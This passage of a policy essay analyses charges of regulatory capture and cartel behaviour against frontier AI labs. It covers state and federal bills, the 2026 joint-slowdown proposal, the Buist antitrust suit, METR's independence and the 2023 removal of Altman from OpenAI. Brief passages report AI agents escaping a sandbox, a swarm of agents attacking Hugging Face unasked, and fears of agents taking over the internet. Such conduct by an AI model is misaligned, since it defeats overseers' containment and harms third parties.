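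| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same, with 72 hours to report incidents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | For: safety groups, and OpenAI and Anthropic once amended. Against: accelerationist donors | Much the same |
| Moratorium on state laws (2025, defeated) | State governments | None for companies | Loss of broadband money, in the Senate version | For: Sacks and large technology companies. Against: Anthropic, safety groups | No AI company; the public, if unregulated models did harm |
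| FRONTIER Act (revised, pending) | Large frontier developers | Audits and transparency reports, but no binding federal safety standards | Government may block a model | The July version had sponsors from both parties | The largest labs |
| MONITOR Act (pending) | Advanced models | Government approval before release | No release without approval | For: Schiff. Sacks opposes any approval process | Every covered developer, and newcomers most if approval is slow |
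| SAFE AI Act (draft) | AI companies | Government evaluators inside companies, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | One Republican backer | Mainly the largest labs |

The state laws fit the barrier theory poorly, because they spare small developers and most of the big labs opposed the strictest one. The moratorium fits corrosive capture very well, because companies would have gained from having no rules. The MONITOR Act is the only measure in the table that includes a government permit to enter the market, the feature most relevant to Stigler's theory.

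A permit requirement is much harder on newcomers than a disclosure requirement. A company can publish a safety framework while it sells its product. If approval takes six months, an established lab can live on sales of its previous model, but a newcomer may have nothing to sell. The officials who decide will also know the established labs better, and may have designed their tests around those labs' models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that opinion has converged on published safety frameworks since 2023, when OpenAI was advocating licences.

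### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In an October 2025 post, Sacks accused Anthropic of a capture strategy based on "fear-mongering". In the same post, Pietsch reported, he called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Jack Clark replied that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder.

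A week after the accusation, Amodei (2025) replied at greater length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that SB 53 exempted any company with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He would have preferred a uniform federal standard but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for one. He also said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense.

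The exemption is strong evidence against Sacks's charge, because a company that wanted to crush start-ups would not ask legislators to exempt them. But Amodei overstated the exemption a little. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that California and New York use revenue only to decide who counts as a "large" frontier developer. A lab with no revenue that trained a model above the compute threshold would still have some lighter duties, although few people would call a company that can afford such a training run a small business.

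The argument about customers is weaker. Most start-ups that buy Claude do not train competing models, so a company could want many start-ups as customers and none as competitors.

The claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" is hard to defend. Advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047, and Amodei later told KQED (*SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*) that Anthropic had "mixed feelings" about the bill because precise tests would soon go out of date. The company endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, weeks before it became law. Anthropic's support probably helped, but Wiener had by then been trying to regulate AI models for a year and a half, at first without the company's backing.

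Sacks's charge is easier to support if it is only that the law suits Anthropic. Anthropic's (2025) endorsement said that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. That could leave competitors to pay for catching up, as a former congressional staffer had suggested to Wei and colleagues. But Anthropic named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar practices, so the competitors who would have to catch up are other large developers with weaker ones. Anthropic also argued that, without a legal requirement, competition would tempt labs to cut back on safety and disclosure. That is a good argument, but a lab could make it either to burden its rivals or because it was worried about safety.

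The dispute resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker said that unnamed people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Amodei wrote that Anthropic tried very hard to make proposals that slowed frontier companies and gave smaller competitors an advantage. SB 53 roughly supports this claim, but the claim will need checking against each new proposal, because a company's interest in regulation can change once it leads the market.

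Kahn sided with Amodei on regulation, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though food safety rules are easier for big chains to follow. The comparison is limited because far fewer people can train a frontier model than can open a restaurant with a modest loan.

*Reverse regulatory capture*, another LessWrong post, describes how companies can use accusations of regulatory capture to block regulation. Because the public distrusts big business, an investor may turn people against a rule that big business hates by saying that the rule secretly helps it. That fits the fight over SB 1047, in which opponents warned that the bill would harm start-ups and the largest companies also lobbied against it. But this does not show whether a particular accuser is sincere, and some of the people who feared for small developers had a real grievance.

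### The case for open models

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, had the strongest complaint. An exemption for small companies does not help them much, because small companies and universities often build on models that large companies have trained and given away.

The June draft of SB 1047 applied the same wording to open and closed developers but would have burdened open ones far more. If Meta had released a covered model and a stranger had fine-tuned it to help with cyberattacks, the draft would have treated the stranger's version as a derivative of Meta's model unless the fine-tuning was very large. Meta would have had to take reasonable measures in advance to stop derivatives from causing critical harm and to make sure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace a derivative's actions. A lab that keeps its model on its own servers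 can watch for misuse, fix a weakness or cut off a customer, but Meta could do none of this once people had downloaded the weights.

Under SB 1047, a cautious lawyer might have told Meta to stop releasing its best models openly. Thousands of start-ups and researchers would then have lost a resource they relied on, although the bill never mentioned them. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned in August 2024 that the bill would harm open-source development and academic research for similar reasons. Closed labs would have gained customers who had no alternative. Open models also let people run AI without the permission of a few companies, which many of their supporters regard as a safety measure. On this view, SB 1047 could have concentrated power even if no one at a closed lab had lobbied for it.

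Open-source developers also worried that officials would later extend the rules. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the number of operations that brought a model under the law, so a developer planning a long project could not have known what that number would be.

Defenders of the bill answered some of these objections. The Assembly committee said that developers needed to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, so nobody would download a model with a hidden kill switch. It also pointed out that the agency could not change the $100 million minimum, which only the legislature could lower. The June draft reserved one of five seats on a new board for a member of the open-source community.

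These answers dealt with the kill switch and with most of the fear of a falling threshold, but not with responsibility for strangers' modifications, where the open developers were largely right about the burden. Still, a heavier burden does not prove favouritism. A developer cannot recall an open model once somebody discovers that it is dangerous, and people can strip out its safeguards. If a model could help kill thousands of people, the public would have good reason to want more care before an irreversible release.

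According to *Anti-Regulatory AI*, the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, asked for open-source exceptions throughout the bill. These would have been an overcorrection, because some of the world's richest companies could have used them. People also disagree about what "open-source" means, and Meta has used the term for models that many specialists say do not qualify. SB 53 mostly avoids the problem, because a company that gives its model away can publish a safety framework as easily as one that sells access.

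### When frontier models fall below the threshold

California and New York both use a threshold of 10^26 training operations to decide which models are powerful enough to regulate. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

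Some of the world's most capable models may therefore fall outside laws meant for them. How many do depends partly on what Kaplan counted, since SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total.

Fixed compute thresholds become outdated as algorithms improve. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If a model takes 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, an equally capable one two years later would take about 1.1 × 10^25 operations and, at the same prices, about $11 million. A fixed threshold would miss the later model. If legislators lowered the threshold to catch it, they would also catch companies that used worse methods and spent $11 million on a much weaker model.

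SB 1047 would have had this problem too. Its $100 million training-cost minimum protected start-ups from an ambitious regulator, but it would also have exempted any frontier lab that learned to train its models for less. Newsom's objection that the bill focused on the most expensive models has held up fairly well.

An efficient leading lab gains from such a threshold because its models can fall below it while a less efficient challenger's exceed it. The evidence is against Anthropic having planned this, though a suspicious reader could see capture here. When it endorsed SB 53, the company said that the threshold might miss some powerful models and that regulators should be able to update it. But legislators, unlike the labs, do not know how much compute the labs use. If outside estimates were wrong for most of a year, nobody outside the company could have said with confidence which models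 the law covered. Requiring large developers to report their training compute to the state in confidence would place almost no burden on them. Coverage could then depend on a company's size and its models' performance in tests, with compute as one piece of evidence.

### The charge that companies use safety to avoid law

AI ethics critics suspect almost the opposite of what Sacks does. They think companies promote safety work to prevent binding laws. *Anti-Regulatory AI*, by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, develops this idea by adapting a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu. In 2003, Wu distinguished technology that helps people avoid existing law from efforts to change the law. Yew and Judge apply their version to six technologies, from encryption to alignment techniques.

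Their best example is safety testing. Labs say their tests are rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous, which makes voluntary promises based on those tests sound sufficient. But when somebody proposes a binding law, the same labs say the science of testing is too young. OpenAI called it "nascent" in 2023, and Amodei used the same idea in 2024 to argue that California should not legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Research funding then grows, which makes the tests look more authoritative without making them compulsory.

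The two statements can be consistent, because a test may be good enough for a company to act on but too crude for a court to base a fine on. Yew and Judge analyse concepts and quote public documents. They do not count cases or trace any law to a company's use of these arguments, and they say they are not claiming that the technologies fail to protect people. Their work establishes that a safety measure can have a second use, but not how often companies adopt one for that purpose.

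The ethics scholars who described companies' influence over regulation as a threat to the rule of law tried to count instances of it in 100 news articles from between late 2023 and early 2025. They drew 25 at random from a collection that experts had assembled and 75 from Reuters coverage around global AI summits and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. They looked for 27 "mechanisms of capture" and found 249 instances. Eleven articles had none. The companies' most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15%.

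The 89% figure covers more than regulatory capture. The list of mechanisms includes hyping a product, playing the victim and breaking existing copyright or privacy law, which are often bad but rarely amount to directing regulation away from the public interest. Disregarding existing law was one of the most common findings, at 17%. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles, since lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of those from Reuters. Pairs of readers at first chose exactly the same mechanisms for just 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then discussed their differences and agreed on a final list. The scholars say their results cannot show what effect these mechanisms had on regulation.

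The study is more useful as evidence of what companies say. None of its 27 mechanisms is specifically what Sacks alleges, which is that a company seeks strict rules to burden its rivals, and its most common narratives are arguments against regulation. This is partly a result of the method, because the scholars were looking for companies that resist regulation. But the pattern is consistent with the votes and lobbying positions on real bills, and with what most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had feared.

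### Who gives regulators their evidence

Regulators could also be captured if they depend on companies for information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. This suggests that businesses were not overwhelming officials with technical evidence in their comments.

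Businesses did not cite themselves unusually often, either. Of all self-citations, about 55% came from 38 commenters, including 13 civil society organisations and 10 businesses. A small group of organisations supplies a good deal of its own evidence to regulators, but it includes companies' critics as well as companies.

The study counted citations without measuring how good they were or whether officials acted on them. Its business category covers many companies besides frontier labs, and it does not separate AI safety groups from the rest of civil society. It also leaves out private meetings and company data that officials cannot find elsewhere. A lab whose engineers meet officials in person may not need to cite research to influence them. Tran and colleagues therefore have good evidence against one route to capture, flooding public comments with technical material, but none about more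 private routes.

### Which designs deserve suspicion

Laws that require approval before a model is released deserve the closest scrutiny, even when their sponsors have no connection with a lab. Requiring approval may be justified for a sufficiently dangerous technology, as it is for new drugs. But Congress should then exempt weaker models, set deadlines for decisions, let applicants appeal, and pay for enough expert staff that the agency does not have to rely on tests from the companies it regulates. The MONITOR Act's supporters should welcome questions about all of these provisions.

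Pre-emption deserves suspicion when the federal duties are weaker than the state duties they replace, and most of all when there are no federal duties. Laws that let a company write its own standard and judge its own compliance also deserve suspicion. SB 53 has this weakness, because a lab could write a vague framework and fully comply with it. Ball notes that large technology firms have often turned existing regulatory structures to their advantage instead of seeking new ones, so critics should watch how companies use SB 53 as closely as how they lobbied for it. Adding independent audits would help, provided the lab does not choose a friendly auditor.

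Disclosure duties that apply only to the largest developers are much less suspect as barriers to entry. A newcomer can meet them, and a company that already publishes its safety practices gains little when its rivals have to do the same. Whistleblower protection is even less suspect because it gives no company an advantage over another, and the people most likely to use it are employees who know something their employer wants to keep quiet.

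## The 2026 call for a joint slowdown and the cartel charge

The cartel charge concerns pacing, the 2026 proposal that frontier labs slow AI development together. Pacing, as its supporters first described it, would have required an agreement between companies, while a slowdown ordered by legislators would not.

### From a staff letter to proposed legislation

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published in July, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research. The letter had 1,134 signatories when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the total later rose to 1,171. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked for the option of slowing down, not for an immediate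 slowdown. One of them, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. Antitrust law has little bearing on the letter's request to the government, but it has considerable bearing on Schulman's suggestion.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

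- Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators continuous access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He also saw the legal problem with the labs agreeing on limits. He thought the government did not need to take part in the labs' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Fortune quoted him.

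Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

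Trump dismissed the idea as a conspiracy. David Sacks replied that the labs could slow down but not "form a cartel", and he opposed both an approval process and a waiver. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the alarm was "becoming a panic". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption. Ferguson's opinion matters more than most because the FTC can sue companies for colluding.

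Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October the labs had asked both Congress and federal regulators for an exemption, and that the administration called the request "moat-digging". Law360 described the exemption as broad, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one. If Law360 was right, the critics had good reason to ask what had changed.

In November, Amodei asked for legislation instead, setting out five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. One speed limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next. He still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He also wrote that a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended industry-wide steps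 similar to embedded evaluators. This suggests that the administration objects to some parts of his plan much more than to others. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture".

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans agreements in restraint of trade. Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court applies the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Judges condemn a few kinds of agreement between rivals, such as price fixing, without examining their effects, because such agreements so rarely do any good. Agreeing to produce less is much the same, because scarcity raises prices. If the only three bakeries in a town agree to halve their output, the price of bread will rise even if they never discuss it.

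Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer that it also benefits competition, for example by leading to a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits. A court might well use this approach for a pacing agreement, since courts are much less familiar with agreements about the speed of research than with agreements about prices.

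Safety is a poor defence against a cartel charge. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society had argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so the society could not defend its agreement by arguing that competition was dangerous. Although the stakes would be higher, a lab that said it had agreed to slow down because racing could kill people would be making the same kind of argument.

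Pacing also has an uncomfortable precedent. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, under cover of a joint research programme. The companies settled without admitting the charge. The case is a good reason not to let companies decide in private which research should go slowly, because the technology these rivals allegedly delayed would have protected the public.

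Joint safety standards carry less antitrust risk than a joint slowdown. Competitors often help write fire and electrical codes, and the law mostly allows it if nobody rigs the process. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to shield a maker of steel conduit from antitrust liability after it packed a meeting with its supporters to keep plastic conduit out of the national electrical code. The labs could probably agree on how to test a model for its ability to help make biological weapons, but agreeing on how fast models may improve is much riskier. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives the labs more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That may well be true of testing, but it does not show that the labs could legally agree to limit the speed of development.

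Rivals may also legally lobby the government together. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled on a publicity campaign by railways for laws against trucking companies. It held that the Sherman Act does not forbid companies to seek a law jointly, even to hurt a competitor. There is an exception for shams, such as baseless objections filed only to tie up a rival. So the labs broke no antitrust law by asking for a waiver, however selfish their motives, and the request isn't itself a cartel.

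People use "waiver" to mean several things. Congress could pass an exemption, which would protect the labs from lawsuits by anyone. The Justice Department or the FTC could say it did not intend to sue, but customers and state attorneys general still could. A Cold War law, the Defense Production Act, gives companies a defence if they cooperate under a voluntary agreement that officials approve and supervise. That would require more government involvement than Amodei asked for in September. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the choice to a panel of contributors. One option was that existing principles could already identify genuine safety cooperation and no exemption was necessary.

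### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* described them as AI users in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers nationwide. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly than they would have under competition. They say subscribers will pay the same price for a worse product as a result.

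The plaintiffs want a court order against the agreement and treble damages, which are three times what subscribers lost. If the court found that the slowdown cost ten million subscribers $2 a month each for a year, the loss would be $240 million and the damages $720 million.

The plaintiffs rely on public statements and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. Eastman (2026), in *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*, adds that they date the start of the coordination to months before that week. The plaintiffs also treat Amodei's remark about a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of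 intent.

The case has several weak points. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to plead facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behavior by rivals is not enough. Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement. The public statements don't show that the executives settled on a speed, a date or a penalty for leaving. Altman could have meant that OpenAI would improve its own safety work without asking anyone's permission. Lehane's confirmation of several weeks of joint work is better evidence, but the companies may have spent those weeks discussing how to test models. Lehane also didn't mention SpaceXAI. A careful company would ask whether a plan needs a waiver, so asking is weak evidence of guilt.

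Harm would also be difficult to prove. Six days is hardly long enough for a subscriber to miss out on an improvement, and nobody knows exactly how good the models would have become without the alleged agreement. The plaintiffs would have a much better case if they obtained messages in which the labs agreed to delay particular models.

No ruling on any of this appears to have come by early December 2026. But the suit shows that someone can make the cartel charge without thinking the danger is fake. The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies invented their safety concerns, and they do not object to the companies' asking for an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, sounds much more like Yudkowsky than like Sacks: he said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety.

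### Can each lab simply stop?

A hypothetical market with two equally good labs shows why the cartel charge is hard to settle. The figures are annual profits in billions of dollars.

| | Lab B races | Lab B slows |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A races** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 18, B earns 4 |
| **Lab A slows** | A earns 4, B earns 18 | A earns 13, B earns 13 |

Each lab earns more by racing, whatever the other does. If B races, A earns 10 by racing and 4 by slowing down. If B slows down, A earns 18 by racing and 13 by slowing down. So both race, although each would earn more if both slowed down. Leo Gao of OpenAI made roughly this argument when signing the July letter, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

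But the labs also earn $3 billion more each when they slow down together, because they spend less on training and their customers have no better alternative. A cartel would therefore want the same pact that safety advocates want in order to gain time. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant this as reassurance, but an antitrust lawyer could use the phrase to argue that the pact protects the labs' profits.

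A pact also needs policing, because either lab could gain another $5 billion by cheating. George Stigler argued in 1964 that detecting secret cheating is the main problem for any cartel. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying commitments on pacing, and the same evaluators would let a cartel detect cheating. Arms-control treaties need inspectors too, so the design of a pact can't show whether its members want safety or profit.

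Sacks answered that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they can just stop. In a passage that Constantin quoted, he wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He is right that a lab may legally slow down alone, because the Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade applies only when at least two parties are involved. Labs do sometimes stop, and in late September Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped from a sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them.

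A lab that is six months ahead of its nearest rival can also wait almost six months and still be in front. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, so Sacks could fairly ask why it doesn't do more of the same. A sceptic may also find it convenient that Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026, seven months before its chief executive argued that everyone had to slow down together.

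The answer fails once a lab has lost its lead. A lab that waits for a year while three others carry on loses its customers and much of its influence, and the world is hardly any safer because the others build the dangerous model anyway. OpenAI paused to repair its own systems, which is very different from deliberately falling behind for a year. Leading labs also don't know exactly how far ahead they are, because their rivals have unreleased models.

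Sacks's wording also leaves unclear whether he wanted the two companies to agree with each other or decide separately. An agreement would be the kind of pact that the *Buist* plaintiffs say is illegal, and Sacks opposed the waiver that would make it legal. If the companies decided separately, they would still face pressure to race, and he had no answer to that.

He would rely on product liability to discipline the labs. Liability gives a company good reason to prevent harms it could afford to pay for. It is much less useful against a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth, because the company would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims. Constantin reports that from 9 December 2026, EU law will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, a strong form in which an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless.

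### Whom the proposals would favour

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. He accepts that Amodei is sincere. But Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and in Karpf's view Amodei has only wanted regulation that gave the company an advantage, such as making its rivals adopt tests it already runs. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise the proposals whenever they get in its way. He would rather have the FTC enforce existing law more aggressively, as its former chair Lina Khan has suggested.

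Whether pacing helps the leader depends on details that Amodei left open in September. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of a competitor. If every lab has to work at half speed, the competitor needs a year to reach Anthropic's present level instead of six months, so Anthropic's lead in time doubles. If the limit applies only to models stronger than today's best, the competitor still gets there in six months, but Anthropic has moved only half as far as it otherwise would, so the gap in capability halves. Karpf's objection is strong against the first rule, which slows every lab equally. The effect of the November proposal for a wait of 60 to 90 days also depends heavily on whether a lab that is catching up has to wait.

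The support from Anthropic's competitors is evidence against Karpf's version of the charge. Altman and Musk would have had good reason to object to a plan that locked in Anthropic's lead, but they endorsed this one within hours. Their support is still consistent with the *Buist* plaintiffs' allegation that the plan benefits all four companies at their customers' expense.

"Moat-digging" is a different accusation from forming a cartel, because it means keeping newcomers out, which a joint slowdown alone would not do. When a cartel restricts output, outsiders have a good opportunity to expand, and a pact between four companies would have left Meta and the Chinese labs free to catch up. To keep rivals out, the companies would also need a barrier to entry, such as an approval process that newcomers found hard to pass. Sacks was therefore right to object to the waiver and the approval process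 together, since the combination would be worse for competition than either alone.

Karpf is less convincing when he says that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei's September essay called on governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier lab, and his November essay proposed a law. Karpf himself complains that Amodei wants the government to mandate Anthropic's own practices. That is a good reason to worry about who writes the rules, but a government mandate is different from self-regulation.

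### Is METR independent?

Amodei's example of an embedded evaluator was METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Sacks questioned its independence in September. Karpf, whose politics are nearly the opposite of Sacks's, questioned it too, quoting the writer SE Gyges. Gyges argues that METR is not meaningfully independent of Anthropic, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

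Karpf also raises a problem with evaluators' pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn for similar work, many will eventually apply for jobs there, and they may not want to annoy a future employer. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from people who have invested in Anthropic. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the law requires it. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

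METR's recent reviews of Anthropic have been more critical than Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In November it added that an earlier Anthropic report had understated how much AI progress at the company was accelerating.

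These reports are good evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic in public, but weaker evidence about the balance of power between them. When METR published its own assessment of the acceleration in November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but the company being inspected still decided what the public could see, which is very close to what Gyges had complained about.

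A law could fix much of this. In the United States, the agency that supervises national banks gets most of its funding from fees those banks pay, but a bank can't withhold its fee because it dislikes an examiner's report. Senior examiners also have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Congress could apply both rules to AI evaluators and give them a right of access that no lab could withdraw. Supervisors with legal powers still make mistakes. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were slow to act before it failed in 2023, but the bank had no power to remove them.

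### Three routes to a slowdown

The labs could slow down under a private pact, a pact with an antitrust waiver, or a statute. The three tests of legitimacy give different results for each arrangement.

| | Authority | Openness | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private pact | Poor: each lab controls its own pace, but no rule lets rivals set one together | Mixed: the executives announced their aims, but not what their staff discussed | Customers can sue; most people affected have no say |
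| Pact under a waiver | Good if Congress grants it, limited if an agency only promises not to sue | Depends on whether the labs must publish the terms | May be worse than with no waiver, because customers may lose the right to sue |
| Statute | Good | Good for the final text, less so for drafts and lobbying | Voters, courts and later legislators can contest or change it |

A waiver would give the labs authority they lack, but it could remove the best check on how they use it. *Buist* may be a weak case, but if it survives long enough, it lets ordinary subscribers demand documents and explanations from four of the world's most powerful companies. If Congress grants an exemption, it should replace that check with something at least as strong. Officials could attend the talks, the labs could publish their agreements, and the exemption could expire after a year unless Congress renewed it. The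 exemption should cover only what the labs need to discuss for safety, and never prices or which customers to serve.

A statute does best on the tests, although people outside the United States would have no vote on it. If Congress let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, as the draft SAFE AI Act would, the labs would not need to agree with each other, and the capture charge would largely replace the cartel charge.

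Sacks switched from the cartel charge to the capture charge between September and November. The two are compatible, because companies can profit both from a private pact and from a badly written law. But if someone rejects both agreements between labs and legislation, the only option left is for each lab to slow down alone, at its own expense and for as long as competition allows. To substantiate the capture charge, Sacks would have to show which of the November principles would burden Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic.

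## Why OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in 2023

Whether Altman's firing supports the charge of illegitimate control depends heavily on why the directors fired him. If they did it to slow AI down, critics have a real example of safety advocates using board seats to impose their beliefs on a company. If they did it because they thought he was misleading them, the episode is much more ordinary. Most of the sworn evidence became public only in 2025 and 2026, through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

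### The board and the five days

OpenAI had six directors in November 2023. Two of them were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The other four voted to remove Altman.

| Director | Position | Ties to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Former employee of Open Philanthropy, which also funded her centre |
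| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Had sat on the board of Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity for EA groups |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora | No known role in an EA group, but sat on the board of Asana, Dustin Moskovitz's software company |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI | No known role in an EA group; co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI |

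In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) listed the four directors' jobs but none of these ties. Removing Altman required four votes on the six-member board, so Toner and McCauley could not have done it without the other two.

- On Thursday 16 November, the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.
- On Friday they announced the decision and took the chairmanship from Brockman, who quit within hours, as Fortune (2023) reported. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) soon added three more departures.
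- Over the weekend the directors negotiated over Altman's return and briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic. On Sunday night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.
- On Monday most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Sutskever joined them.
- On Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI decided to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and D'Angelo kept his.

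People began calling the removal a coup almost immediately. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley later testified that the directors had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". Khosla attributed the removal to effective altruism, which he called the directors' "religion".

### Three explanations

If the directors wanted to slow AI down, one would expect them to have focused their discussions before the vote on releases, training runs or the pace of research, and to have looked for a more cautious successor. One would also expect them to have wanted Altman out even if he had been completely honest with them.

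If the board removed Altman because it had stopped trusting him, there should be a list of false things he told its members or things he failed to tell them. Some of the complaints should also have come from people who did not share Toner's and McCauley's background. A candid chief executive with the same commercial plans could have kept the job.

The third possibility is a personal power struggle. In that case, we would expect the people who complained to have had a grudge or something to gain, and to have waited until they had the votes. They would probably not have tried very hard to find out whether the complaints were true.

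Four people voted, and they need not have had the same reasons.

### What the board told the public

The directors' announcement gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It used the word "safety" only when describing Murati's job. According to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026), the directors wrote on Sunday that his "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company.

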